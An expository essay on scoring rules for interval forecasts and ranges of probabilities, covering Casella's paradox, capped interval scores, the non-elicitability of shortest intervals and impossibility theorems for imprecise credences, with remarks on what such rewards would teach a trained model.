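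Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) studied this problem in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, for losses that add size and coverage linearly like this, and Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) call it "Casella's paradox" in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. Choosing a better $c$ doesn't solve it, because for a normal belief the reward gives 90% coverage only if $c$ is about $0.103/\sigma$. The developer would have to know the model's uncertainty on each question before asking it.

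We can stop the collapse by making the penalty for width level off. In one proposal from Casella and colleagues, the penalty for an interval of width $w$ is $w/(w+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant, so it is always smaller than the reward for a hit. The best interval's coverage still varies with the question. If $\lambda$ is 10 and the belief is normally distributed, that coverage is about 96% for a standard deviation of 1, 97% for 10 and 99.9% for 100.

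Schlag and van der Weele's own rule is for quantities with known bounds. It pays nothing for a miss, and for a hit it pays

$$\left(1-\frac{w}{r}\right)^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma},$$

where $r$ is the length of the possible range and $\gamma$ is the minimum coverage wanted. They prove that if the belief has a single peak, the best interval contains the most likely values and has coverage of at least $\gamma$, even for a risk-averse reporter. That is a real advantage over the interval score, which assumes that the reporter simply minimises the expected penalty. But "at least" can be far from "exactly". On a scale from 0 to 100 with $\gamma = 0.9$, someone with a normal belief centred on 50 and a standard deviation of 5 does best with an interval about 28 wide, which has 99.5% coverage. The honest 90% interval is 16 wide. This rule would suit someone who wants to know which values are most plausible,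 but it can't train a model to make "90%" mean 90%.

### A cap on the interval score

The interval score has no upper limit, so one enormous miss can outweigh everything else in a training batch. A developer might cap the penalty to prevent this, but the cap brings back the problem of narrow ranges on hard questions.

Suppose we ask for 80% intervals and cap the penalty at 200. For the quantity that is uniform on 0 to 100, the honest interval never costs more than 180, and it is still the best report. Now let the quantity be uniform on 0 to 1,000. The honest interval runs from 100 to 900, and its width alone is 800, so it costs 200 whatever happens. A narrower interval at least has a chance of costing less. If its width is $w$ and it lies well inside the range, a hit saves $200-w$ compared with the cap. A near miss also saves something, until the distance from the interval uses up the rest.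 The expected saving is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left[(200-w)\,w + \frac{(200-w)^2}{10}\right],$$

which is largest at a width of about 89. The best-paid "80% interval" therefore has 9% coverage. If the quantity is uniform on 0 to 10,000, the best width is still 89, and the coverage is 0.9%.

Once a report reaches the cap, a larger miss doesn't lower the score further, so the score works like a fixed reward for containing the true value, minus a penalty for width. A high enough cap does little harm when the questions are similar in size and difficulty. It does the most harm on a mixed set, where the highly uncertain questions are also those on which an honest wide interval matters most.

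We can bound the penalty without this side effect by compressing the scale before scoring, as with the logarithm, but using an increasing function that has an upper limit. For positive quantities, $x/(x+k)$ with a positive constant $k$ runs from 0 to 1. If we apply it to both endpoints and the truth, the interval score stays proper and can never exceed $2/\alpha$. But the signal is weak for large values, because everything far above $k$ ends up close to 1. With $k = 100$, 10,000 becomes 0.990 and 20,000 becomes 0.995.

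### Why no score elicits the shortest interval

Someone who asks for "a 90% interval" may well want the shortest interval that contains the truth with 90% probability. If the belief is symmetric with a single peak, this is the same as the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out the same probability on each side. The two differ when the belief is lopsided. For example, if zero is the most likely value and larger values are steadily less likely, the shortest interval starts at zero, while the equal-tailed one leaves out the lowest 5% of the probability.

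The interval score can then rank reports in a way that looks perverse. Askanazi and colleagues give an example of a quantity between 0 and 1 whose density is highest at 0 and falls steeply. The shortest interval with 75% coverage is 0.13 wide and has an expected penalty of 0.29. A misplaced version of the equal-tailed interval is 0.19 wide and has only 70% coverage, but its expected penalty is 0.26. The wider interval scores better despite its lower coverage because its endpoints are closer to the quantiles that minimize the expected penalty.

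It is natural to ask for a different score that targets the shortest interval instead. Brehmer and Gneiting show that none exists for broad classes of distributions. Their argument is short, and one of their examples (which they take from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash) makes it concrete. Suppose we want 80% intervals, and consider two beliefs:

- Belief A spreads 80% of the probability evenly over 0 to 1 and the other 20% evenly over 2 to 5.
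- Belief B spreads 80% evenly over 0 to 2 and the other 20% evenly over 2 to 5.

The shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1 under A and 0 to 2 under B. In a blend with 99% of the weight on A and 1% on B, the interval from 0 to 1 contains only 79.6% of the probability, so the shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2. The same is true for any positive weight on B, however small.

Suppose that some score always made the shortest interval the unique best report. Let $G$ be the expected penalty for reporting "0 to 1" minus that for reporting "0 to 2". It must be negative under A and positive under B. An expected penalty is an average over outcomes, so under a blend with weight $\lambda$ on B it is

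$$G_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,G_A + \lambda\,G_B.$$

This changes gradually as $\lambda$ rises from 0, so for small enough $\lambda$ it is still negative, and "0 to 1" is still the better report. But the shortest interval is already "0 to 2". The score fails because a slight change in belief can make the shortest interval jump, while the expected score changes only gradually.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result beyond beliefs made of flat blocks. It also holds for counts, for any class of distributions that contains all the single-peaked ones with a given peak of 1 or more, and for continuous classes that include distributions with gaps beside the shortest interval, along with their shifted, stretched and blended versions. They leave open whether it holds if every value has a positive density, as it does for blends of normal distributions. In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction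 Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) also prove that no score elicits the shortest interval, for a different class of distributions and with infinite penalties allowed. A suitable score might still exist for some narrow family of beliefs, but a developer can't count on a language model's beliefs staying within one.

No reward can elicit an 80% interval even if any interval with exactly 80% probability is accepted, not just the shortest. Take two beliefs that both give one interval, $I$, a probability of 80%, while another interval, $J$, has 90% under one belief and 70% under the other. If the expected reward is highest for all 80% intervals and no others, it must be higher for $I$ than for $J$ under each belief, and therefore also under an equal mix of the two. But both intervals have exactly 80% probability under the mix, so their expected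 rewards should be equal.

Counting hits works as a reward if we fix the interval's width instead of its probability, so that the model can't choose the width. For example, to elicit the interval of width 10 that is most likely to contain the truth, we can give one point for a hit and nothing for a miss. Brehmer and Gneiting show that this is essentially the only score that works.

### Naming the quantiles

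Askanazi and colleagues consider a researcher who has to compare two sets of interval forecasts. The researcher knows that both forecasters aimed for 90% coverage, but not which quantiles they used. One may have left out 5% on each side, and the other 2% below and 8% above. If both sets have the right coverage, the usual advice is to prefer the one with narrower intervals. If one falls short, the researcher has to decide how much extra width to accept for each additional percentage point of coverage.

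They ask for a loss that trades width against coverage without collapsing the interval to a point, favours the shortest interval with the right coverage, and requires no knowledge of the true distribution. None of the popular losses they examine meets all three requirements in general. With a normal distribution, going from 95% to 94% coverage shortens the interval by about 4%, so if the penalty for losing that percentage point is smaller than 4% of the width, the 94% interval scores better. With a uniform distribution, the same step shortens the interval by only about 1%. The right penalty therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which the researcher doesn't know.

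Askanazi and colleagues take this as a reason to give up intervals and ask for whole distributions, which known scores can compare. That is a sound choice when the forecaster can supply a distribution, but their result doesn't require it, because the difficulty comes from leaving the quantiles unstated. When both sides know which quantiles the interval should report, the interval score already rewards honest reporting, though lopsided beliefs produce somewhat wider intervals than necessary.

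Infinitely many intervals can satisfy a request for "a 90% interval", so the request has to name the quantiles, such as 5% and 95%, and the reward has to match them. Most beliefs then have one correct answer, though with small counts several can tie. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, then 1 to 2 and 0 to 3 are both correct 80% intervals, and both have an expected interval score of 3. Fissler and colleagues show that an interval is in general not elicitable if the request instead fixes one endpoint or the midpoint by some other feature of the belief, as in "an 80% interval centred on your mean".

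The quantiles needn't be symmetric. If the penalty is $\lambda_l$ for each unit by which the truth falls below the interval and $\lambda_u$ for each unit above it, the best endpoints are the quantiles at levels $1/\lambda_l$ and $1-1/\lambda_u$. A reward for the 2% and 92% quantiles should therefore use penalties of 50 and 12.5. If the prompt asks for 90% intervals but the penalty is 10 per unit on each side, the model will learn to give 80% intervals labeled as 90%.

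The model mustn't choose the level either. For the quantity that is uniform on 0 to 100, the honest interval at level $1-\alpha$ has an expected interval score of $100-50\alpha$, where lower is better. That is 95 for a 90% interval and 51 for a 2% one, so a model that could pick its own level would learn to give honest but tiny intervals with almost no confidence.

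## Why can no single score reward an honest range of probabilities?

A meteorologist who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% reports two numbers, a lower and an upper probability. A score assigns each report one penalty if it rains and another if it stays dry. Several theorems show that no ordinary score makes "50 to 70%" the best report for this meteorologist and some other range the best report for a colleague with different evidence. The interval score, by contrast, does make two honest quantiles the best report.

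### Charging for width

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) adapts the Brier score, where lower is better, to ranges. For a report $[p,q]$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it stays dry, so the formula always uses the end of the range that is closer to the truth. The meteorologist's range of 50 to 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.25 if it doesn't. A report of 0 to 100% gets no penalty in either case, so this vacuous range always gets the best possible score.

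Betting has the same problem, although Seidenfeld and colleagues remark that theorists usually ignore it. Suppose we ask people for the highest price they would pay for a bet and the lowest price at which they would sell it. They can pretend to be less sure than they are by moving the two prices apart, in the hope of getting better terms.

Adding the width $q-p$ to the penalty raises the vacuous range's penalty to 1, but it can also reward false precision. The range from 0.25 to 0.75 gets a penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whether or not it rains, while the single number 0.5 gets only 1/4. A forecaster whose honest range is 0.25 to 0.75 can therefore reduce the penalty by 5/16 by claiming to know that the chance is exactly 50%.

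Perhaps the charge is just too high. If we charge $c$ per unit of width instead of 1, the penalties are as follows:

| Charge $c$ | 0.5 exactly | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | Cheapest report centred on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5 exactly |

All these reports are centred on 0.5, so each gets the same penalty whether or not it rains, and no belief about the rain can change their order. If $c$ is below one half, the report with the lowest penalty runs from $c$ to $1-c$. When $c = 0.25$, that report is honest for a forecaster whose range is 0.25 to 0.75. But it also has the lowest penalty for a forecaster whose honest range is 0.4 to 0.6, and for one who knows that the chance is exactly 50%. The width of the best report depends on the developer's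 choice of $c$, not on the forecaster's evidence.

We could also score the two ends separately and add the results. Seidenfeld and colleagues define a penalty for the lower end $p$, which is $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $1+p^2$ if it stays dry, and a penalty for the upper end $q$, which is $1+(1-q)^2$ if it rains and $q^2$ if it stays dry. Each is a Brier score plus an extra 1 in one kind of weather, regardless of the report. If a forecaster knows nothing about the rain, the honest report of 0 to 1 gets a total penalty of 2 whether or not it rains, while a report of exactly 0.5 gets only 1.5.

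The same thing happens with less extreme ignorance. The honest range of 50 to 70% earns the meteorologist a penalty of 1.34 if it rains and 1.74 if it doesn't, while "exactly 60%" earns 1.32 and 1.72. In general, replacing a range with its midpoint lowers the penalty by half the square of the range's width. Used separately, the two scores can elicit both ends of the range from a forecaster who judges each report by its worst case. This is one way around the impossibility, but it stops working once we add the scores into a single number.

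### Why other formulas fail too

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for the lower and upper probability of an event, so no other formula of this kind can succeed where these two fail. Continuous means that the score has no sudden jumps as the report changes, and real-valued means that it gives a real number for each report and outcome. Seidenfeld's group presented the theorem at a conference in 2011 and published it in a journal in 2012.

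The meteorologist has no single expected penalty to minimise, so it is unclear what would make a score "strictly proper". Seidenfeld and colleagues call the question ill-formed until we name a decision rule, which says how someone who holds a probability range chooses between options. Their theorem covers every decision rule that meets two conditions. First, someone whose range shrinks to one number must minimise the expected penalty as usual. Second, if one report's penalty is never higher than another's, the rule must allow that report in a choice between the two.

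The argument starts with forecasters who hold a single probability. The score has to be strictly proper for them too, since "60 to 60%" is also a range. An earlier theorem by Schervish says what this requires. If $g_1(x)$ is the penalty for reporting $x$ when it rains and $g_0(x)$ the penalty when it stays dry, then

$$g_1(x) = g_1(1) + \int_x^1 (1-t)\,\lambda(dt), \qquad g_0(x) = g_0(0) + \int_0^x t\,\lambda(dt),$$

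where $\lambda$ is a way of weighting the numbers from 0 to 1 that gives some weight to every stretch of them. A constant density of 2 produces the Brier score. As $x$ rises, the penalty for rain always falls and the penalty for dry weather always rises, and both come from the same $\lambda$. On a graph with the rain penalty on one axis and the dry penalty on the other, the single probabilities form a falling curve. For the Brier score it runs from (1, 0), for a report of 0%, to (0, 1), for a report of 100%.

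Wherever we put a range on this graph, the score gives someone no reason to prefer the honest report. If we put "50 to 70%" below the curve, with a penalty of 0.12 for rain and 0.30 for dry weather, the score is no longer proper for single probabilities. Someone who believes that the chance is 65% would get a penalty of 0.1225 or 0.4225 for saying so, and would do better to report the range whether or not it rains. If we put the range above the curve, at 0.20 and 0.40, the meteorologist does better to report "exactly 60%", which has penalties of 0.16 and 0.36. If the range lies exactly on the curve, it has the same two penalties as some single probability, and the meteorologist has no reason to choose one over the other.

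### The same result from weaker premises

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, prove a slightly more general theorem. They are philosophers who ask how accurate a belief is, not how much to pay for a report, but their measure of inaccuracy is a penalty in all but name. They show that six premises can't all be true:

- A belief can be a range of probabilities.
- The inaccuracy of a belief depends only on the belief and on what happens.
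- A single number, which may be infinite, measures this inaccuracy.
- Ranges that are nearly the same are nearly equally inaccurate.
- If a belief is acceptable to someone, so is any other belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
- A rational person finds their own belief acceptable and no other.

Their proof rests on the fact that at least two different ranges must have the same penalty for rain, and it doesn't mention expected penalties. If the ranges 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 have equal rain penalties, we already have such a pair. If not, we can move from one range to the other by two routes, either sliding both ends up together or raising the upper end first and then the lower end. The rain penalty changes without jumps on each route, so at some point it is halfway between the penalties of the original two ranges. The ranges at these halfway points are different but have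 the same rain penalty.

The two ranges have the same penalty when it rains, and one of them has a penalty no higher than the other's when it stays dry, so reporting that one is never worse. A forecaster whose honest range is the other one therefore has no reason to report it. Single probabilities avoid this problem because there is only one path between two numbers on a line, so every report can have a different rain penalty.

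The ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.1875 to 0.5 are such a pair under the Brier score with an added penalty of 1 per unit of width. If it rains, both receive a total penalty of 0.5625. If it stays dry, the first still receives 0.5625, but the second receives only about 0.35.

This version covers more ways of choosing between reports than the original. It applies to a forecaster who judges each report by its worst case, to one who averages over the range, and to anyone else who doesn't reject a report in favour of one that is no better in any weather. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also extend it to other formal models of belief, and say that a more powerful topological result extends it from one event to any finite number.

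### Treating a range as one of its points

A weaker requirement is that the honest range be among the best reports, even if others tie with it. Many scores meet this requirement, including a useless one that gives every report the same penalty. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler therefore add some conditions that any sensible penalty should meet. If every number in one range is closer to the truth than every number in another, the closer range must get a lower penalty. Extending a range with numbers that are further from the truth than all the rest must not lower its penalty, and extending it with closer numbers must not raise it. Finally, no belief should have an alternative that gets a lower penalty in every case.

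They prove that under these conditions, each range has exactly the same penalties as one single probability inside it. Take the range from 0.5 to 0.7. Its penalty for rain must lie between the rain penalties for 0.5 and 0.7, so it equals the rain penalty for some number $x$ in the range. Similarly, its penalty for dry weather equals the dry penalty for some number $y$ in the range. If $x$ is larger than $y$, the range has a lower penalty than any number between them, rain or dry, so a forecaster who believes one of those numbers has a belief that the range always beats. If $x$ is smaller than $y$, the numbers between them always beat the range. The conditions rule out both cases, so $x$ and $y$ are equal.

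The simplest score of this kind gives each range the Brier penalty of its midpoint. Under that score, "exactly 60%", "50 to 70%" and "20 to 100%" all receive the same penalty, so training on it would teach a model where to centre its ranges but not how wide to make them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler admit that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what people believe.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar result by a shorter argument. Her example is a coin whose chance of landing heads you know only to be between 5% and 95%. Many philosophers say that your belief should then be that whole range. She measures accuracy from 0 to 1, with higher scores being more accurate, and assumes that the measure is continuous for single probabilities. She also assumes that no range or single probability is dominated, meaning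 that no alternative is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in one.

Suppose accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty for single probabilities, and that the range from 5% to 95% has an accuracy of 0.64 if the coin lands heads. A single probability of 40% also has an accuracy of 0.64 on heads, and 0.84 on tails. If the range's accuracy on tails were above 0.84, it would dominate 40%, and if it were below, 40% would dominate it. For neither to dominate the other, the range must have an accuracy of 0.84 on tails, which makes the two beliefs equally accurate whatever happens. By the same reasoning, any other range has a single probability that matches its accuracy on both outcomes.

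Schoenfield doesn't need to assume anything about how accuracy changes from one range to the next. Her key assumption is that nothing dominates a range. She argues that, for those who favour ranges, some evidence calls for each one, and it would be odd to require a belief that another belief is guaranteed to match or beat. A developer choosing a reward could reject this assumption and let some ranges be dominated, as they are under a penalty for width. But then the honest report of a dominated range isn't the best report either.

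Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, note that this argument covers only a proposition and its negation, such as heads and tails. It also leaves open whether ranges might be permitted. They extend the result to questions with more possible answers. They find that, under further constraints on how to measure accuracy, for any set of distributions there is a single distribution that is as accurate as the set. For many of the sets that someone with vague evidence might hold, some single distribution is guaranteed to be more accurate.

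When ranges and single numbers tie, a person can rationally switch from a single number to a range and back without learning anything new. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out this consequence of the standard accuracy-based approaches in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They consider it a defect and propose a framework in which moving arbitrarily from a single number to a range is always irrational, though the reverse move can be rational. In training, a tie means the reward gives no reason to prefer either report, so something other than the score has to decide which one the model gives.

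### When honesty must be best under every probability

Under Singh and colleagues' more demanding definition, a score for ranges is proper if the honest range has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in that range. If the meteorologist's honest range is 50 to 70%, no other report can have a better expected score for any chance of rain from 50% to 70%. The score is strictly proper if each other report also has a strictly worse expected score than the honest range under at least one of those probabilities.

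They prove that no score is strictly proper in this sense, and that a merely proper one must give every report the same score. The proof compares a forecaster who knows nothing with one who is sure the chance is exactly 60%. Under a proper score, "0 to 100%" must do at least as well as "exactly 60%" for the first forecaster, whatever the true chance is, including 60%. For the second forecaster, "exactly 60%" must do at least as well as "0 to 100%". The two reports therefore have the same expected score when the chance is 60%, and the same argument works for any other chance.

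This rules out a useful score. On the graph of expected Brier penalties, the line for each single number touches the arch of honest reports at one point, but the line for "0 to 100%" would have to touch it everywhere. That is possible only if the arch is a straight line, and then the lines for the other reports must coincide with it, so the expected penalty would be the same whatever the model reported.

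The one small exception is that the score can still penalize someone who called rain certain when it stayed dry, or impossible when it rained. Otherwise, the penalty can depend on the weather but not on the report, so training on the score would teach a model almost nothing.

This theorem doesn't need continuity, but its result depends heavily on the definition. Few people would expect one report to be best under every probability from 50% to 70%, when even a choice between 0.55 and 0.65 depends on which of those probabilities is right. The meteorologist might be satisfied with a score under which no other report does at least as well as the honest range under all of them. Singh and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such a score, but the argument from two ranges with the same rain penalty does, at least for continuous scores.

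Singh and colleagues think the forecaster's indecision is a key factor behind the earlier impossibility results as well as their own theorem. It explains their theorem better than it explains the earlier results. A meteorologist who always judges by the worst case is never undecided, yet the proof by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler still applies. Singh and colleagues also find that announcing a decision rule in advance isn't enough for a large class of rules, and they have to add randomness to get a positive result. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), which discusses classifiers that can give several labels when they are unsure, notes that work on such scores continues.

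### Which premise should go?

Although continuity seems more like a mathematical convenience than a principle, dropping that premise would help only if the score jumped near every possible report, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's proof works inside any region of ranges, however small. They can see reasons for an occasional jump in the penalty, for example where a range shrinks to a single number, which may signal much better evidence. But with jumps near every report, a slight change to "50 to 70%" could alter the reward abruptly, for no reason related to the weather.

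The philosopher Jim Joyce's views prompted Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's paper. They report from conversation that he thinks a single number can measure the inaccuracy of a belief only if the belief is a single probability. One way to develop this idea is to treat the inaccuracy of a range as a range too. If someone's range for the probability of rain is one third to two thirds and it rains, the Brier penalty is the range from 1/9 to 4/9.

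Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that this reasoning would go too far. Suppose Jim is confident that it often rains in Seattle and equally confident that Munich is in northern Germany. He is right about Seattle and wrong about Munich, and a single score for his overall accuracy depends on how much each question matters to him. If this vagueness about accuracy is a reason to stop scoring ranges with a single number, it is also a reason to stop scoring ordinary probabilities that way. Without numerical scores, they say, many existing arguments that beliefs should obey the laws of probability lose their support.

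That is a serious problem for Joyce, who relies on those arguments. It matters less for a developer designing a reward, because averaging scores over many questions already involves deciding how much each one counts. The developer's more practical problem is that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of a single number, so the developer has to turn a set of penalties from 1/9 to 4/9 into one number before training can use it.

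Schoenfield's second argument applies to any accuracy measure, numerical or not. It covers ranges centred on 50%, such as the one for the mystery coin. Someone with such a range assigns it to both heads and tails. So if accuracy depends only on the confidence in each proposition and on whether it is true, the range is equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails. The same holds for a belief of exactly 50%. If the range were more accurate than 50% when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails. It would then dominate 50%, but Schoenfield assumes that nothing does. So the range is never more accurate than 50%. If accuracy isn't a number, the two might be impossible to compare, but even then accuracy gives no reason to prefer the range.

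Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop the requirement that a rational person find only their own belief acceptable. If Jules believes to degree 0.9 that it will rain and Jim believes it to degree 0.901, the requirement implies that each should regard the other as irrational, which seems excessive. Joyce defends the requirement by arguing that people who expect some other belief to be more accurate than their own have a reason not to rely on their own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this shows only that your own belief should be among those you expect to be most accurate, which leaves room for ties.

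Their other reason is that the width of a range and its accuracy measure different things. Alison, a historian, knows that the American president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill believes it too, but only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents wore them. His belief about Arthur is as accurate as Alison's, though his evidence is much worse. If the width of a range reflects the quality of the evidence, then beliefs of very different widths can be equally accurate. This is a plausible account of what ranges are for, but it doesn't show how to reward them. A score that depends only on the report and the outcome can't reward a range for having a width that matches the evidence.

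The most radical response is to reject probability ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take this view and see the theorem as one more reason for it. Schoenfield argues for a conditional version: if only accuracy justifies beliefs, then no evidence can require a range. She accepts that people needn't always have an exact probability, but suspects that how confident they are may then be indeterminate, rather than represented by a set of probabilities. She doubts that sets are the right account partly because theorists haven't agreed on how someone with a range would behave differently from someone with a single probability.

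In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends ranges and proposes one such difference. He considers a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in your range. Suppose you are unsure whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and part of your evidence is an open letter in favour, which grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If you had thought the pause was exactly as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it, this small amount of extra evidence should lead you to think it helps. If your probability was a wide range around 50%, the whole range moves up a little but still includes figures below 50%, so you still have no verdict.

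DiGiovanni's main argument for ranges is the familiar one that a single number is often arbitrary, especially when considerations point in different directions and you have no good way to weigh them. The usual answer is to take a weighted average of the probabilities in the range, but he replies that the weights are often just as arbitrary. He uses the well-known example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 units long. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than one half is 1/2 if you treat all side lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if you treat all face areas as equally likely, and 1/8 if you treat all volumes as equally likely. Averaging also loses the information that you had no good way to choose the weights.

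DiGiovanni admits that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary too. It isn't clear why a range should stop at 70% and not at 71%. He thinks the real boundaries are vague, and that a range is an imperfect model of them but a less arbitrary one than a single number. This is a reasonable defence of holding such a belief, but it makes reports of the belief harder to check. If there is no fact about whether 71% belongs in the range, then "50 to 70%" and "50 to 71%" may be equally honest, yet a strictly proper score would have to score them differently.

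An obvious objection to ranges is that the best human forecasters of world events give precise probabilities, and their Brier scores are clearly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that a range isn't the same as a number picked at random from it, so this record doesn't show that ranges would have done worse. It also doesn't show that every extra decimal place helps, or that the same skill carries over to questions about the distant future. Ranges could therefore still be reasonable for unfamiliar questions. These replies are weaker for questions similar to those the forecasters have predicted well, because their numbers evidently contain information that a very wide range would discard.

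DiGiovanni also denies that performance alone can settle which beliefs are rational. He thinks people who claim that precise beliefs lead to "better decisions" usually assume precise beliefs when judging which decisions are better. If he is right, the theorems are no evidence against holding a range, since they concern only what a score can reward. But a developer who trains a model on scored outcomes can reward only performance, so even a sound argument for holding ranges wouldn't provide a way to reward the model for reporting them honestly.

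## What changes to the scoring scheme get round the impossibility?

The impossibility theorems apply to a score that turns one report and one outcome into one number. Researchers have tried to get around them by scoring the two ends of a range separately, asking for several forecasts, adding a random draw, or replacing the score with choices between bets. Others drop the requirement that the honest report be the only best one. Whether a scheme works depends heavily on how a forecaster who has no single probability makes choices.

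### How someone with a range chooses

Different decision rules for probability ranges can lead to different choices. Suppose the meteorologist, whose range for rain is 50 to 70%, can choose one of three gifts. The table shows each gift's average value for different chances of rain.

| Gift | Chance of rain 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 if it rains | €5.00 | €6.00 | €7.00 |
| €15 if it stays dry | €7.50 | €6.00 | €4.50 |
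| €5.50 for certain | €5.50 | €5.50 | €5.50 |

The worst-case rule, called Γ-maximin in the literature, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that is the certain €5.50.

E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. The rain gift is best if the chance of rain is 60% or more, and the dry gift is best if that chance is 60% or less. The certain €5.50 is never best, so E-admissibility rules it out, although the worst-case rule picks it.

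Maximality, the rule DiGiovanni uses, permits all three gifts, because none of them is worse than another under every probability in the range. The certain €5.50 is permitted because it beats the rain gift when the chance of rain is 50% and the dry gift when it is 70%.

Economists often use a fourth rule, named after Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. With a weight of 0.6 on the lowest, the rain gift is worth €5.80, the dry gift €5.70 and the certain gift €5.50, so the meteorologist chooses the rain gift.

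For someone with a single probability, all four rules amount to choosing the option with the highest expected value. They can lead to different choices only when someone has a range of probabilities, so a scheme that makes honest reporting the best choice under one rule may not do so under another.

### Two penalties in strict priority

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way round their own theorem with the two penalties whose sum rewards false precision. Each is a Brier penalty for one end of the range, plus an extra 1 in dry weather for the lower end and in rain for the upper end. If the chance of rain is $P$, the expected penalty for a lower end of $r$ is

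$$1 + r^2 - 2Pr.$$

This expected penalty falls as $P$ rises, so for every report the worst case is the lowest probability in the forecaster's range. If that is $p$, the worst-case penalty is $1+r^2-2pr$, which is smallest at $r=p$. The extra 1 for dry weather makes dry weather the bad outcome whatever the report. Without it, the worst case would depend on the report. For the upper end $s$, the expected penalty is $s^2+2P(1-s)$, which rises with $P$, so the worst case is the highest probability in the range, and that is also the best report. A meteorologist who judges by the worst case therefore gives 50% for the lower end and 70% for the upper end.

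This fails if the penalties are added together, because the forecaster then has one worst case for the total instead of one for each end. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank the penalties. The forecaster first compares reports by the penalty for the lower end and uses the other penalty only to break ties. All reports that start at 50% tie for the lowest worst-case penalty on the lower end, and among these, the honest range of 50 to 70% has the lowest worst-case penalty on the upper end. The honest range is the unique best report whichever penalty comes first. The same is true for a forecaster who first discards the reports that aren't E-admissible and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. For several events, the forecaster compares two penalties per event, again in a fixed order.

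The scheme drops the assumption that a score is a single number. Adding the two penalties together with a very small weight on the second does not reproduce strict priority. If the upper end's penalty counts a thousandth as much as the lower end's, the worst case for the total is a 50% chance of rain. The best upper end is then also 50%, so the meteorologist reports "exactly 50%".

A developer could keep the penalties apart by giving each end of the range its own output in a network, trained on its own penalty. But the scheme relies on a worst-case rule, while ordinary training works with averages over outcomes. On average, each penalty rewards the same report as the ordinary Brier score, so training would move both ends towards the same observed frequency. To keep the ends apart, the developer would have to supply the set of probabilities over which to take the worst case, which is the information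 the range was supposed to provide.

### Asking for every acceptable forecast

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) keep an ordinary strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, but no longer assume that the forecaster makes only one report. They consider all the single-number forecasts that the forecaster would find acceptable under that score. The decision rule determines what these forecasts reveal.

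Under E-admissibility, a forecast is acceptable if it is best under some probability in the forecaster's set. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for each probability is that probability itself, so the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. This holds even if the set has gaps. If a forecaster relies on two experts, one saying 40% and the other 60%, only those two forecasts are acceptable.

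Under maximality, a forecast of 50% is also acceptable, because any lower forecast does worse if the chance is 60% and any higher one does worse if it is 40%. In general, the acceptable forecasts are the closed convex hull of the set, which for a single event means every forecast from the set's lowest point to its highest.

Filling in gaps can add opinions that nobody holds. In one of Schervish and colleagues' examples, two experts agree that two events are independent. The first expert gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the second gives 60% and 80%. In an even mixture of the two opinions, the events are no longer independent, because the first event has a probability of 50% overall but 56% if the second event happens.

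The worst-case rule returns a single number, which depends on the score. Under the Brier score, a report of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains, so its expected penalty is the same for any chance of rain. If the forecaster's range includes 50%, that is the best report in the worst case. Otherwise, the best report is the end of the range nearest to 50%. Another strictly proper score has a penalty of $1-3x^2+2x^3$ for rain and $2x^3$ for dry weather, where $x$ is the reported chance of rain. These penalties are equal at about 57.7%, so the best report under this score is 57.7% if the range includes it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to it.

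| Forecaster's range | Worst-case report, Brier score | Worst-case report, other score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 30 to 70% | 50% | 57.7% |
| 50 to 70% | 50% | 57.7% |
| 10 to 40% | 40% | 40% |

The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a number that can be 1, 2 or 3. If we ask for the probability of each value and add up the Brier penalties, the worst-case rule gives a third to each. If we instead ask for the probability that the number is at most 1 and the probability that it is at most 2, the rule gives 50% to both. This implies 50% for 1, 50% for 3 and 0% for 2, so a forecaster with no information appears certain that the number isn't 2.

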